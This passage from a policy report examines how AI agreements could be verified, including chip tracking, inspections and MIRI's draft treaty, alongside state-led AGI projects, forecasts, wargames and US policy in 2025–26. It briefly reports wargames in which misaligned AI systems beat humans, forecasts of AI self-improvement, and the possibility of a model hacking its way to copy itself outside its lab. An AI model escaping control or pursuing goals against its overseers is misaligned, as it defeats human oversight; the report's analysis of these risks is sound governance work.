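In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Arms control is usually said to be rare because each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they find this explanation incomplete, since a state can ease that fear by letting inspectors in.

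In one model of arms agreements, one state might arm in secret and another might inspect it. A deal has to be transparent enough that the inspecting state would probably catch cheating, but secure enough that the inspecting state would not do better by exploiting what it learned, for instance in an attack.

The transparency requirement depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a secret effort costs k and succeeds in any given period with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the cheater than being punished. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a deal can deter cheating when

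[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the other state finds out, which it always does once the effort succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a one in three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, they need an 88 per cent chance of detecting it. A national project that pooled chips and staff could therefore need much closer inspection than the companies it replaced, because it could cheat faster.

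Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspections, the inspecting state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. This partly answers the objection that superintelligence would be too decisive for any government to give up. But it requires inspections that detect cheating almost perfectly and reveal nothing else that could harm the inspected state, and AI inspections may not meet either condition.

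Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. These rivals had many other reasons to distrust one another, so the figure does not show that fear of inspectors caused most of the spending.

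In Coe and Vaynman's theory, the risk a country takes by accepting inspections depends partly on who owns the inspected sites. They imagine one country with a free press, where civilian firms with no security role own those sites, and another where the military runs them and the government conceals much of what it does. The second country risks more, because inspectors might also learn about its other weapons, its economy or dissent among its officers. Nationalising the American AI laboratories would move them towards the second case.

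### Telling AI projects apart

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this theory and a second one, from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, to AI. The second considers how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Missiles in silos are large, stay in one place and look like nothing else. Fermenters like those in the Soviet programme are much harder to classify as military or civilian, and the factories around them may contain many unrelated trade secrets.

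Some technologies are hard to verify in only one of these ways. Outsiders cannot tell what a uranium plant is for, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments have tolerated this partly because nuclear plants are separate from other military activity, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons were difficult in both ways by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had become so useful to armies and businesses that inspecting them would have revealed too much. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for these weapons.

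AI as a whole looks more like the anti-satellite case. Daley points out that the same chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. But he considers frontier training easier to monitor than most uses of AI, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power, and relies on few suppliers.

A state project could make either problem better or worse, depending on where the government put it.

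| Arrangement | Telling permitted from prohibited work | What a rival's inspectors might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies' shared data centres** | Hard, because customers' jobs, research and government work use the same chips. | Trade secrets, and something about any military or intelligence work on the site. |
| **Separate civilian state project** | Easier at the project's own sites, although other data centres still need checking. | The project's training methods, but little about the armed forces. |
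| **State project on military sites** | Easier only if the project has its own chips. | Training methods, and perhaps the base's defences and other work. |

The Apollo-style programme that Chessen and Martell want would fit the middle row, and SCSP's cluster on a military base, under a general, would fit the last. Projects in the middle row are the most promising for an agreement, because a project with one purpose and its own buildings would resemble a nuclear plant more than a satellite network. But it would be hard to keep a project in that row, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would want to use its models.

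### The methods and their readiness

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) survey the tools that inspectors might use. Their survey suits national projects because they assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that well-funded states will try to cheat. They find that most of the methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

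Inspectors would begin by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Because few companies can make the most advanced chips, inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to its destination. Finding the chips that manufacturers have already sold would be harder.

Satellites and other remote sensors can identify the largest data centres by their size, heat and power supply. They are much less useful for finding out what the chips inside are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably infer a chip's workload from its power consumption if a state was trying to mislead them.

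On-site inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that nobody removed any. They could check how the operators used the chips by rerunning a sample of jobs and comparing them with the data centre's activity records. If the confirmed jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a prohibited training run. But the inspectors would need somewhere to rerun the jobs without leaking secrets, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be very hard to build a data centre that both sides trust.

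One of the more promising methods limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training a large model across many groups requires much more communication between them than using a finished model to answer questions. Inspectors could install and guard such limits with small changes to existing equipment, without seeing the project's code. This would reduce the tension that Coe and Vaynman describe, though inspectors would still need access to the building.

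Engineers could also attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record its activity or stop it from doing prohibited work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for testing in less than two years and could then be fitted to existing chips. Other hardware might show roughly where a chip is by measuring how quickly it exchanges signals with servers in known places. For now, a capable state could probably defeat these devices.

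Compliance with shared testing standards is hard to verify because a government could submit one model for testing and use another. Secure areas on a chip can help prove that the two models are the same without revealing their contents. But existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a state, and researchers still lack reliable tests for many of the most important abilities.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, and governments could protect whistleblowers. These methods have a long history in arms control and can reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as a secret research programme. They may be less effective in a state project, where staff would have security clearances and could go to prison for talking to a foreign inspector.

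State ownership would put a country's frontier chips and records under one authority, which would make the chips easier to count. But a company that breaks an agreement has to deceive both foreign inspectors and its own government, which has reason to help catch it. A state project would have to deceive only other countries, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

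*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why better technology does not always make verification easier. Small satellites and AI can help a state check compliance with an agreement, but they can also make the information it collects more useful for espionage.

Daley expects this problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will then use that doubt to demand more access, which will increase the first state's fear of spying. AI could speed up the cycle by drawing new conclusions from old data. A record of when a laboratory's chips were busy, for instance, might later reveal how it schedules its experiments. Daley does not measure how strong this effect would be, and he argues largely by comparison with nuclear arms control.

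His best example is the test-ban negotiations of early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. No scientific finding made seven inspections adequate and three inadequate. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

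To slow the cycle, Daley would design monitoring so that the inspected state could see what inspectors had collected, kept and shared. Recent research has measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley says it remains conjecture that anyone could do the same for a whole AI monitoring system under attack by a state.

### Finding a hidden state project

MIRI has also published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with rough estimates of how easily a covert project could be found. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and expect that intelligence services could probably also find sites a tenth of that size. They are less confident about smaller sites, although a small site would also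 take much longer to train a large model.

These judgements come without probabilities, and they concern buildings. A whole programme also needs staff, suppliers and money, which give spies more to notice. But a government that ran the programme could weaken one of the main safeguards, the domestic search for chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on each country's own authorities to find chips within its borders while foreign inspectors watch. They concede that this may not give enough assurance if the country undermines its own search.

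An unsuccessful search should reassure a government more if the search was likely to find a violation. Suppose Washington believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret project. If a search would find such a project nine times out of ten and finds nothing, Washington should lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. If the search would find it only three times out of ten, the estimate should fall only to 15 per cent. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes and attributed the lack of direct evidence to the Iraqi government's skill at concealment.

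Daley also notes that if inspectors discover a prohibited run only after the developers have trained and copied the model, they are too late to warn anyone.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, sets out how governments could impose the halt that Barnett and Scher favour. The United States and China, as the main members, would form an Executive Council and could later admit others. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either government could veto its decisions.

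The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold Belfield suggests for regulation and about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek's R1. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that developers used only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

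Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored site. Private companies could still own their chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and the Executive Council could cap production to stop any country from stockpiling chips.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because better methods would undermine a limit on compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, one chip would be more than enough for work that had required 16. Medical, industrial and other specialised AI research could continue. To verify compliance, officials from both countries would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies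 employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. They admit that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

A government that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection", with access to the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus. With China and the United States as the only founding members, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Soviet Union's veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention.

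More dangerously, the draft lets the accusing government act alone if it has credible evidence of a bid for superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. The other members promise not to treat proportionate action as aggression. The treaty would therefore give members a right to carry out the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect. A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise while a rival bombs its data centres, so a blocked inspection could become a serious crisis.

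A government running its own AI project would also find the draft's protections for whistleblowers difficult to accept. The draft covers public officials and forbids members to prosecute them for reporting violations. The United States would have to promise not to punish an employee who told the coalition, and so China, about a secret American programme. Governments would hesitate to make that promise because it would make secret programmes easier to expose, but for the same reason it might deter cheating better than many inspections could.

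Scher and colleagues do not expect either country to sign the whole agreement soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits as political support grows. Countries could also declare their largest data centres first and smaller ones later, to give inspectors time to prepare. But a slow start also gives states longer to hide chips.

They also acknowledge that a covert state project could defeat the agreement, and that it is hard to predict how well its defences would work. Even with inspections, leaders might eventually face the trust dilemma again, having to choose between accepting the risk that someone else was secretly building superintelligence and abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

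### Government projects under an agreement

The MIRI draft would prohibit a national project to build AGI, but a state could still own data centres, run existing models and develop AI for medicine. The technical body could authorise training above the limit for safety evaluations and other work it judged safe, unless the United States or China objected. One possible condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, so the draft leaves room for a multinational project once alignment research has progressed much further.

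In Daley's own example, the United States and China could continue their national projects but would declare every training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to slow down, and each would have warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they thought a lead could be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to warn its rival. The scheme might reduce the danger of a surprise attack or a panicked build-up, but it would not stop either project from losing control of its own system.

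Both arrangements carry a risk of breakout. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using AI, and they accept that this shortens the time a country would need to break out. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding the industry could take a decade or more.

A breakout could be short, judging by the drafters' own figures. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. At the same speed per chip, a declared site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in about three hours, and could match the compute used for Grok 3 in about seven weeks. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore repeat the largest training runs of early 2025 before sanctions had much effect. Getting from there to superintelligence could still take much longer after years without frontier research.

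A state-run project would make it easier to break out of an agreement, since one authority would already control the chips, the researchers and site security. A government that relied on private companies would first have to take over their data centres, which foreign governments might notice. On the other hand, a few large sites are easier for a rival to disable, which is partly why Scher and colleagues favour consolidating chips.

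Countries that withdrew from the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable their large clusters, but a government planning a breakout would presumably ignore both rules. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures but leave them out of the draft. These include switches that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Without similar measures, the main protection against breakout would be the threat of force, which is least convincing against the two countries most able to break out.

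### Exemptions for defence and national security

The main existing laws on AI would do little to help inspectors because they largely exempt defence. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Act does cover systems that also have civilian users.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which bind developers that place such models on the European market. These developers must notify the European Commission of any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American company that wants European customers therefore has to tell a foreign authority about its largest models. If the US government took over that company and kept the models for its own use, the notification requirement would no longer apply.

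The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. Governments may also exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law and the country's own democratic institutions. The convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use, although loss of control might begin during that research. China did not take part in negotiating the convention.

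The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar gap, because it requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, and only of their peaceful nuclear activities. An AI agency that copied this arrangement closely could end up inspecting almost every developer except the American and Chinese state projects.

A state programme could fall outside most current rules, so nationalising a laboratory could exempt its work from them. Governments could still negotiate a new treaty that covers military programmes, as they did for missiles in 1987. The MIRI draft covers such programmes, but it allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, which would give a government a reason to put its AI project on a military base. Scher and colleagues recognise that treating sites differently might make the agreement look unfair.

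### Paying for verification before a treaty

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification unit inside a national project because governments may not want an agreement until AI frightens them, when it would be too late to start designing the verification equipment. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was made more than a year earlier. A project that hoped to build AGI in three years would have to fund this work from the start to have much chance of finishing it in time.

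Scher and Thiergart list urgent work, including tamper-resistant processors, data centres that rivals could trust, systems for tracking chips and better protection for model weights. A national project would be unusually well placed to help, because it could test the devices on its own chips under realistic conditions and would need some of them anyway for its own security. Berg and Ho imagine an Apollo-sized budget, one per cent of which would provide about $2.4 billion a year for this work.

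But China would have little reason to trust an inspection device that its main rival designed in secret, because the rival might have built in a way to spy or cheat. Daley therefore recommends that experts test possible systems together before governments settle their negotiating positions, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used some of the group's ideas. AI negotiators could not wait 20 years, so he suggests short rounds of testing with frequent revisions.

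A verification unit would also depend on project leaders who had promised to win a race. They could cut its budget or refuse to let foreign experts see its results. Giving the unit its own funding from Congress and permission to publish most of its work might be safer. Even then, the rest of the project could undo what the unit achieved, for example by building covert data centres. Scher and colleagues ask governments not to build them, since each one would give rivals another reason to doubt a later declaration.

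## Forecasts, surveys and simulation exercises

Preparing inspection equipment in advance makes sense only if governments may eventually want an agreement. Several groups of forecasters have estimated how likely that is, and how likely a state is to lead the development of advanced AI. They have said much less about how an agreement and a state-led project would affect each other. Simulation exercises include states, companies and treaties together, but under rules that the designers wrote.

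### Four scenarios and a treaty

In spring 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop on how American policy could reduce the risk from misaligned AI. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists attended, and an average of five or six answered each question. The published figures are medians, so when five people answered, the figure is the middle person's estimate.

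The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In "Gatekeeper", a multinational non-governmental organisation owns the only superintelligent system and supports an agency, modelled on the IAEA, that prevents anyone from building a rival. In "The Pause Perdures", society chooses not to build anything much more capable than GPT-4. In the third, people hand more and more decisions to competing companies' AI systems until the human population starts to fall. In the fourth, a company secretly uses AI to improve itself and humanity dies out.

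None of the four scenarios centres on a single state's project, although "Gatekeeper" resembles a multinational one. A more detailed story for the pause comes close to a national project under an agreement. In it, the US government is one of four developers able to train a model at least as good as GPT-5. Washington then leads a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and China joins to keep its access to chips. The organisers gave no probability for any of the scenarios. They also decided in advance that the futures with common limits on AI would turn out well, so the scenarios are not evidence that such limits work.

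Workshop participants gave a 16 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States and China would sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. They gave an 8.5 per cent chance that the American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5 per cent chance that the Chinese president would.

Participants may have been too pessimistic about domestic regulation. They gave a 15 per cent chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026, but President Biden ordered such reporting a few months after the forecast, in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order is weak evidence about the chances of a treaty, which would also need China's consent.

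The participants expected a shock to make governments more willing to act. They put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 10 per cent, or 30 per cent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, defined as one serious enough for a senior leader of a major power to express concern publicly. They also thought compute limits would let more companies keep up with the leaders, raising the chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030 from 51 to 68 per cent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors usually means more risk, but the participants who studied this question thought slower progress would matter more.

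### How likely the state is to take charge

Forecasts of the probability of state control range from 12 to 40 per cent, partly because the questions differ. One of the lowest comes from *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, a question open to users of the website Metaculus. Octagon AI reported the highest in June 2026, using prices from Kalshi, a market where traders bet real money on future events. The most careful attempt at a forecast is a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

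| Forecast | Who answered | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus workshop, 2023** | 5 or 6 people on average | A government project or nationalised company builds the first AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. | About 20% |
| **Metaculus question, December 2024** | 69 forecasters | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation. | 12% |
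| **Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025** | 6 forecasters and 5 policy experts | A US government-led project builds the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, if that AI is first built in the US by the end of 2035. | 34% |
| **Kalshi, June 2026** | Traders, in 419 contracts | The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. | 40% |

The Kalshi event is the easiest to satisfy, since taking over one small company would count. The price is also weak evidence, because traders had staked a few hundred dollars in all, at up to a dollar a contract. The price had been 37 per cent in March, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). In April it fell by nine percentage points and recovered two days later, for no known reason.

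Anderson-Samways and Delaney set a much stricter test, under which the government must decide when training starts and stops and must acquire the finished model to use as it chooses. Participants thought a consortium of several laboratories was the most likely form, at 14 per cent, followed by a contract with one company at 9 per cent. They gave 4 per cent each to a government laboratory and to nationalisation during development, and 3 per cent to legally compelling a company. These figures total 34 per cent, most of it for arrangements that could leave companies in private hands.

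Participants also estimated a 46 per cent chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control any such project. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, such control would make foreign inspections harder to accept than at a civilian agency.

The organisers supplied data on 35 American innovations in five overlapping categories. The government had led 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs but 78 per cent of very expensive projects. Weighting the categories equally gives an estimate of 59 per cent. The participants' final estimates were well below that, mainly because they expected the government to prefer supporting private companies and to move too slowly to start a project in time. Several thought it was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. Their uncertainty ranges averaged 11 to 61 per cent, and few of them changed their minds during the three hours of discussion.

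None of these forecasts covers a project and an agreement together. The 2023 workshop put the chance of state control at 20 per cent and of a treaty at 16 per cent. If the two were independent and the estimates covered the same period, the chance of both would be about 3 per cent, but they are unlikely to be independent. The main reason Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants gave for expecting a project was fear that China was catching up, which would also make a treaty harder to negotiate. But a frightening accident might make governments want both.

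### What AI safety leaders worry about

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent, and individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

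Some of the survey's answers bear on concentrated power, though it did not ask whether a state should build advanced AI or sign a treaty. When asked where their community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger of AI itself taking over. One respondent expected national security agencies to handle AI-assisted bioterrorism, but also thought those agencies were a likely source of authoritarian rule. Giving the same agencies control of a project would have both effects.

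The fields that respondents most wanted to expand included relations between China and the United States, as well as policy and advocacy. One respondent wanted the survey to treat an AI slowdown or moratorium as a separate category, which they would have supported much more.

These answers concern where extra money and staff would be useful, so they don't show that respondents consider dictatorship more likely than loss of control. Respondents may think that too few people work on the risk of dictatorship. A critic also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended essays promoting this concern. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that a summit on existential risk would naturally attract people who worry about it.

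### Playing governments and companies

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and two technology companies competing to build advanced AI. Each turn covers about two years. Teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and a facilitator decides the results, often with dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

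The players came from think tanks, university courses, AI companies, insurers and student groups, among others. Of the games, 21 took place in Britain. At least 39 included someone who was working in AI development or governance, or training to do so. Most teams had two or three people.

In most games, governments competed indirectly, by funding companies or buying their services. In a "large minority" the states competed directly, often after nationalising a company or forming a partnership with one. Full nationalisation was more common in China, whose government and company teams often acted as one from the start. American governments usually formed partnerships, which often left companies to decide whether to release the final system. The rules contributed to this difference, because American teams had to overcome simulated opposition from Congress or the courts to nationalise a company.

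Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually cheated. Under an optional rule, facilitators privately asked each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more work into verification. The question may have given some players the idea of cheating. Agreements also fared worse when a simulated election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, though this may reflect how the players saw Republicans as much as what a Republican president would do.

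Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that combining nationalisation with international agreements gave players the best chance of solving their coordination problems. Evidence on having both a project and an agreement is rare, but this comes from only a few games, in which deception sometimes broke the agreement and led to cyberattacks or war. Players also portrayed companies as less careful than either government, which would favour state control if real companies and officials behaved that way.

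The games also support some of the warnings about war. In "quite a few" games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often required each state to promise that the others would keep their independence and form of government, whoever built advanced AI first. They could not say what would make the winner keep that promise. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced system over safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game. Real leaders might be more cautious, since players lose nothing outside the game, which lasts less than five hours on average.

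Gruetzemacher and colleagues give few exact counts of what happened. The three facilitators helped design the game and interpreted the results, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper is better evidence of how agreements can fail than of how often they would fail.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs games in which one player controls the AI systems, whose goals may conflict with people's. One participant has described two of these games. In the first, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities while the other players acted as expected, and the AI systems won easily. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. The results of these two games depended heavily on which government was assumed,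 before play began, to be competent and to want a pause.

RAND's exercises examine a government's decisions in more detail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior American officials, debated a crisis and advised the president. Such an exercise can show which options officials would consider and what information they would lack. But it cannot test whether China would accept or keep an agreement, because all the participants advise the same government.

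In a second RAND exercise, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. A state running its own AI project would have an even stronger reason to hide a failure, including from foreign governments it had promised to warn.

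### Whether risk probabilities can guide policy

Much of the argument for or against a project depends on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on estimates of that likelihood. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by studying how often smaller ones hit the Earth. Nobody has comparable records or a tested theory for human extinction caused by AI. On this view, forecasters are guessing, and a democratic government should not impose burdensome restrictions on people based on a guess it cannot justify to them.

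The estimates also vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. For "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, the range was from almost zero to 1 per cent. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers might settle the dispute between worried and sceptical participants, whose estimates were about 20 percentage points apart. The answer to one of the best questions it found would be expected to narrow that gap by only one point.

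A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that they can judge very small probabilities. If one forecaster always gave the true probability of an event, and another did the same but never went below 1 per cent, the second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

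The best reply is that a government has to judge the danger even if it ignores the numbers, because starting a project, signing a treaty and doing nothing all depend on some view of it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney defend their own forecasts similarly. They write that if experts and professional forecasters can't agree, the question is probably very hard, and a reader's intuition is even more likely to be wrong. This is a good reason to distrust intuition, but it does not show that the forecasts are accurate.

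Rough estimates can still be useful when a decision depends only on whether a risk is above some level. The merger in the earlier example cut the chance of losing control by a tenth but added three percentage points to the chance of dictatorship, so it reduced total risk only if the chance of losing control was above 30 per cent. If extinction estimates are a fair guide to that chance, most experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would reject the merger, even though their estimates differed hugely. The safety leaders surveyed in 2026 would be divided, since the middle half of their estimates ran from 14 to 50 per cent. The comparison is loose, because people could lose control of AI without dying out, and the 2026 question also covered disasters unrelated to AI.

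The effects of the merger in that example are invented, and no forecast or survey described here asked how much a government-led project would change either risk. The Metaculus workshop asked paired questions about other policies. For example, participants gave a 90 per cent chance that AI agents built on language models would start improving themselves, but a 67 per cent chance if the law restricted software access to the models. Answers to similar questions about a project, with and without a treaty, would be less distorted by a forecaster who exaggerated every risk equally, because the ranking of the options would stay the same. They would still mislead if forecasters exaggerated one risk more than another. Someone who greatly overestimated the risk of loss of control and underestimated the risk of dictatorship, for instance, could favour a merger that made the world more dangerous.

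## What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The US government became more involved with AI companies between November 2025 and October 2026. It launched a scientific programme that officials compared to the Manhattan Project, arranged to test new models before their release, and barred foreigners from two of the most capable ones for 18 days. It also agreed to talk to China about AI. These steps show how a government uses its power over AI and how other countries respond, though they fall well short of a state project to build AGI or a treaty to limit one.

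### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, a year after the USCC asked Congress for a Manhattan-style race to AGI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program.

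Despite that language, the Mission is a programme for applying AI to science, and the order never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, will combine supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories on one platform. Researchers will use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum information science.

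The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Every year it must report to the president on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships. It does not have to report whether its AI systems behave as intended. That omission would be serious in an AGI project but is less surprising in a programme to speed up work on fusion and new materials.

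The Energy Department might direct the training of some scientific models, such as one of plasma physics, closely enough to meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project. But the order gives it no such authority over the general-purpose models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Companies take part as partners, under agreements that specify who owns the results. In December 2025 the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025).

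The Department of Energy has since chosen nearly 300 projects across all 50 states. It also promotes scientific models with open weights as shared infrastructure for researchers. Anyone can download these models, including users in China, so the government probably doesn't expect them to give it a decisive advantage over China.

The order sets no budget and makes the work depend on money from Congress. In June 2026 Japan became the Mission's first international partner, and each country planned to contribute $500 million over five years if its legislature approved the money, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The American share comes to $100 million a year. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would spend about 2,400 times as much, though the Mission as a whole will cost more than its partnership with Japan.

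Eleven joint teams from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, particle physics and autonomous laboratories, with access to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The two governments signed a statement of intent in January and announced the plan in June, which shows that an American state programme can admit an ally fairly quickly. Japan is also one of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposed AGI project, but the hard part there would be getting the United States to share votes and control of the model weights, which the science partnership did not require.

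The Energy Department is acquiring much of what a frontier project would need, including secure computing, rules for vetting researchers and working relationships with AI companies. A future president could try to redirect the Mission towards AGI, but Congress would have to fund it and the companies would still own far more chips. Admitting foreign inspectors would be harder than at a purely civilian site, because the department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a government would worry about what else the inspectors might learn there.

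### Review before release

In 2026 the companies' models became good enough at finding software flaws to worry the White House. On 2 June Trump signed a second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

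A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, who use the model to strengthen their defences before it reaches everyone else. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump postponed the signing and the final order cut this to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

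Participation is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in its section on model testing authorises compulsory licensing of new models, so officials who found a dangerous ability could not use that section to stop a release. This is weaker than Belfield's regulation and starts later, once a model exists. The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons. They have some bearing on loss of control, since a system would probably need to be good at hacking to copy itself to outside machines, but being good at hacking does not mean that a system would disobey.

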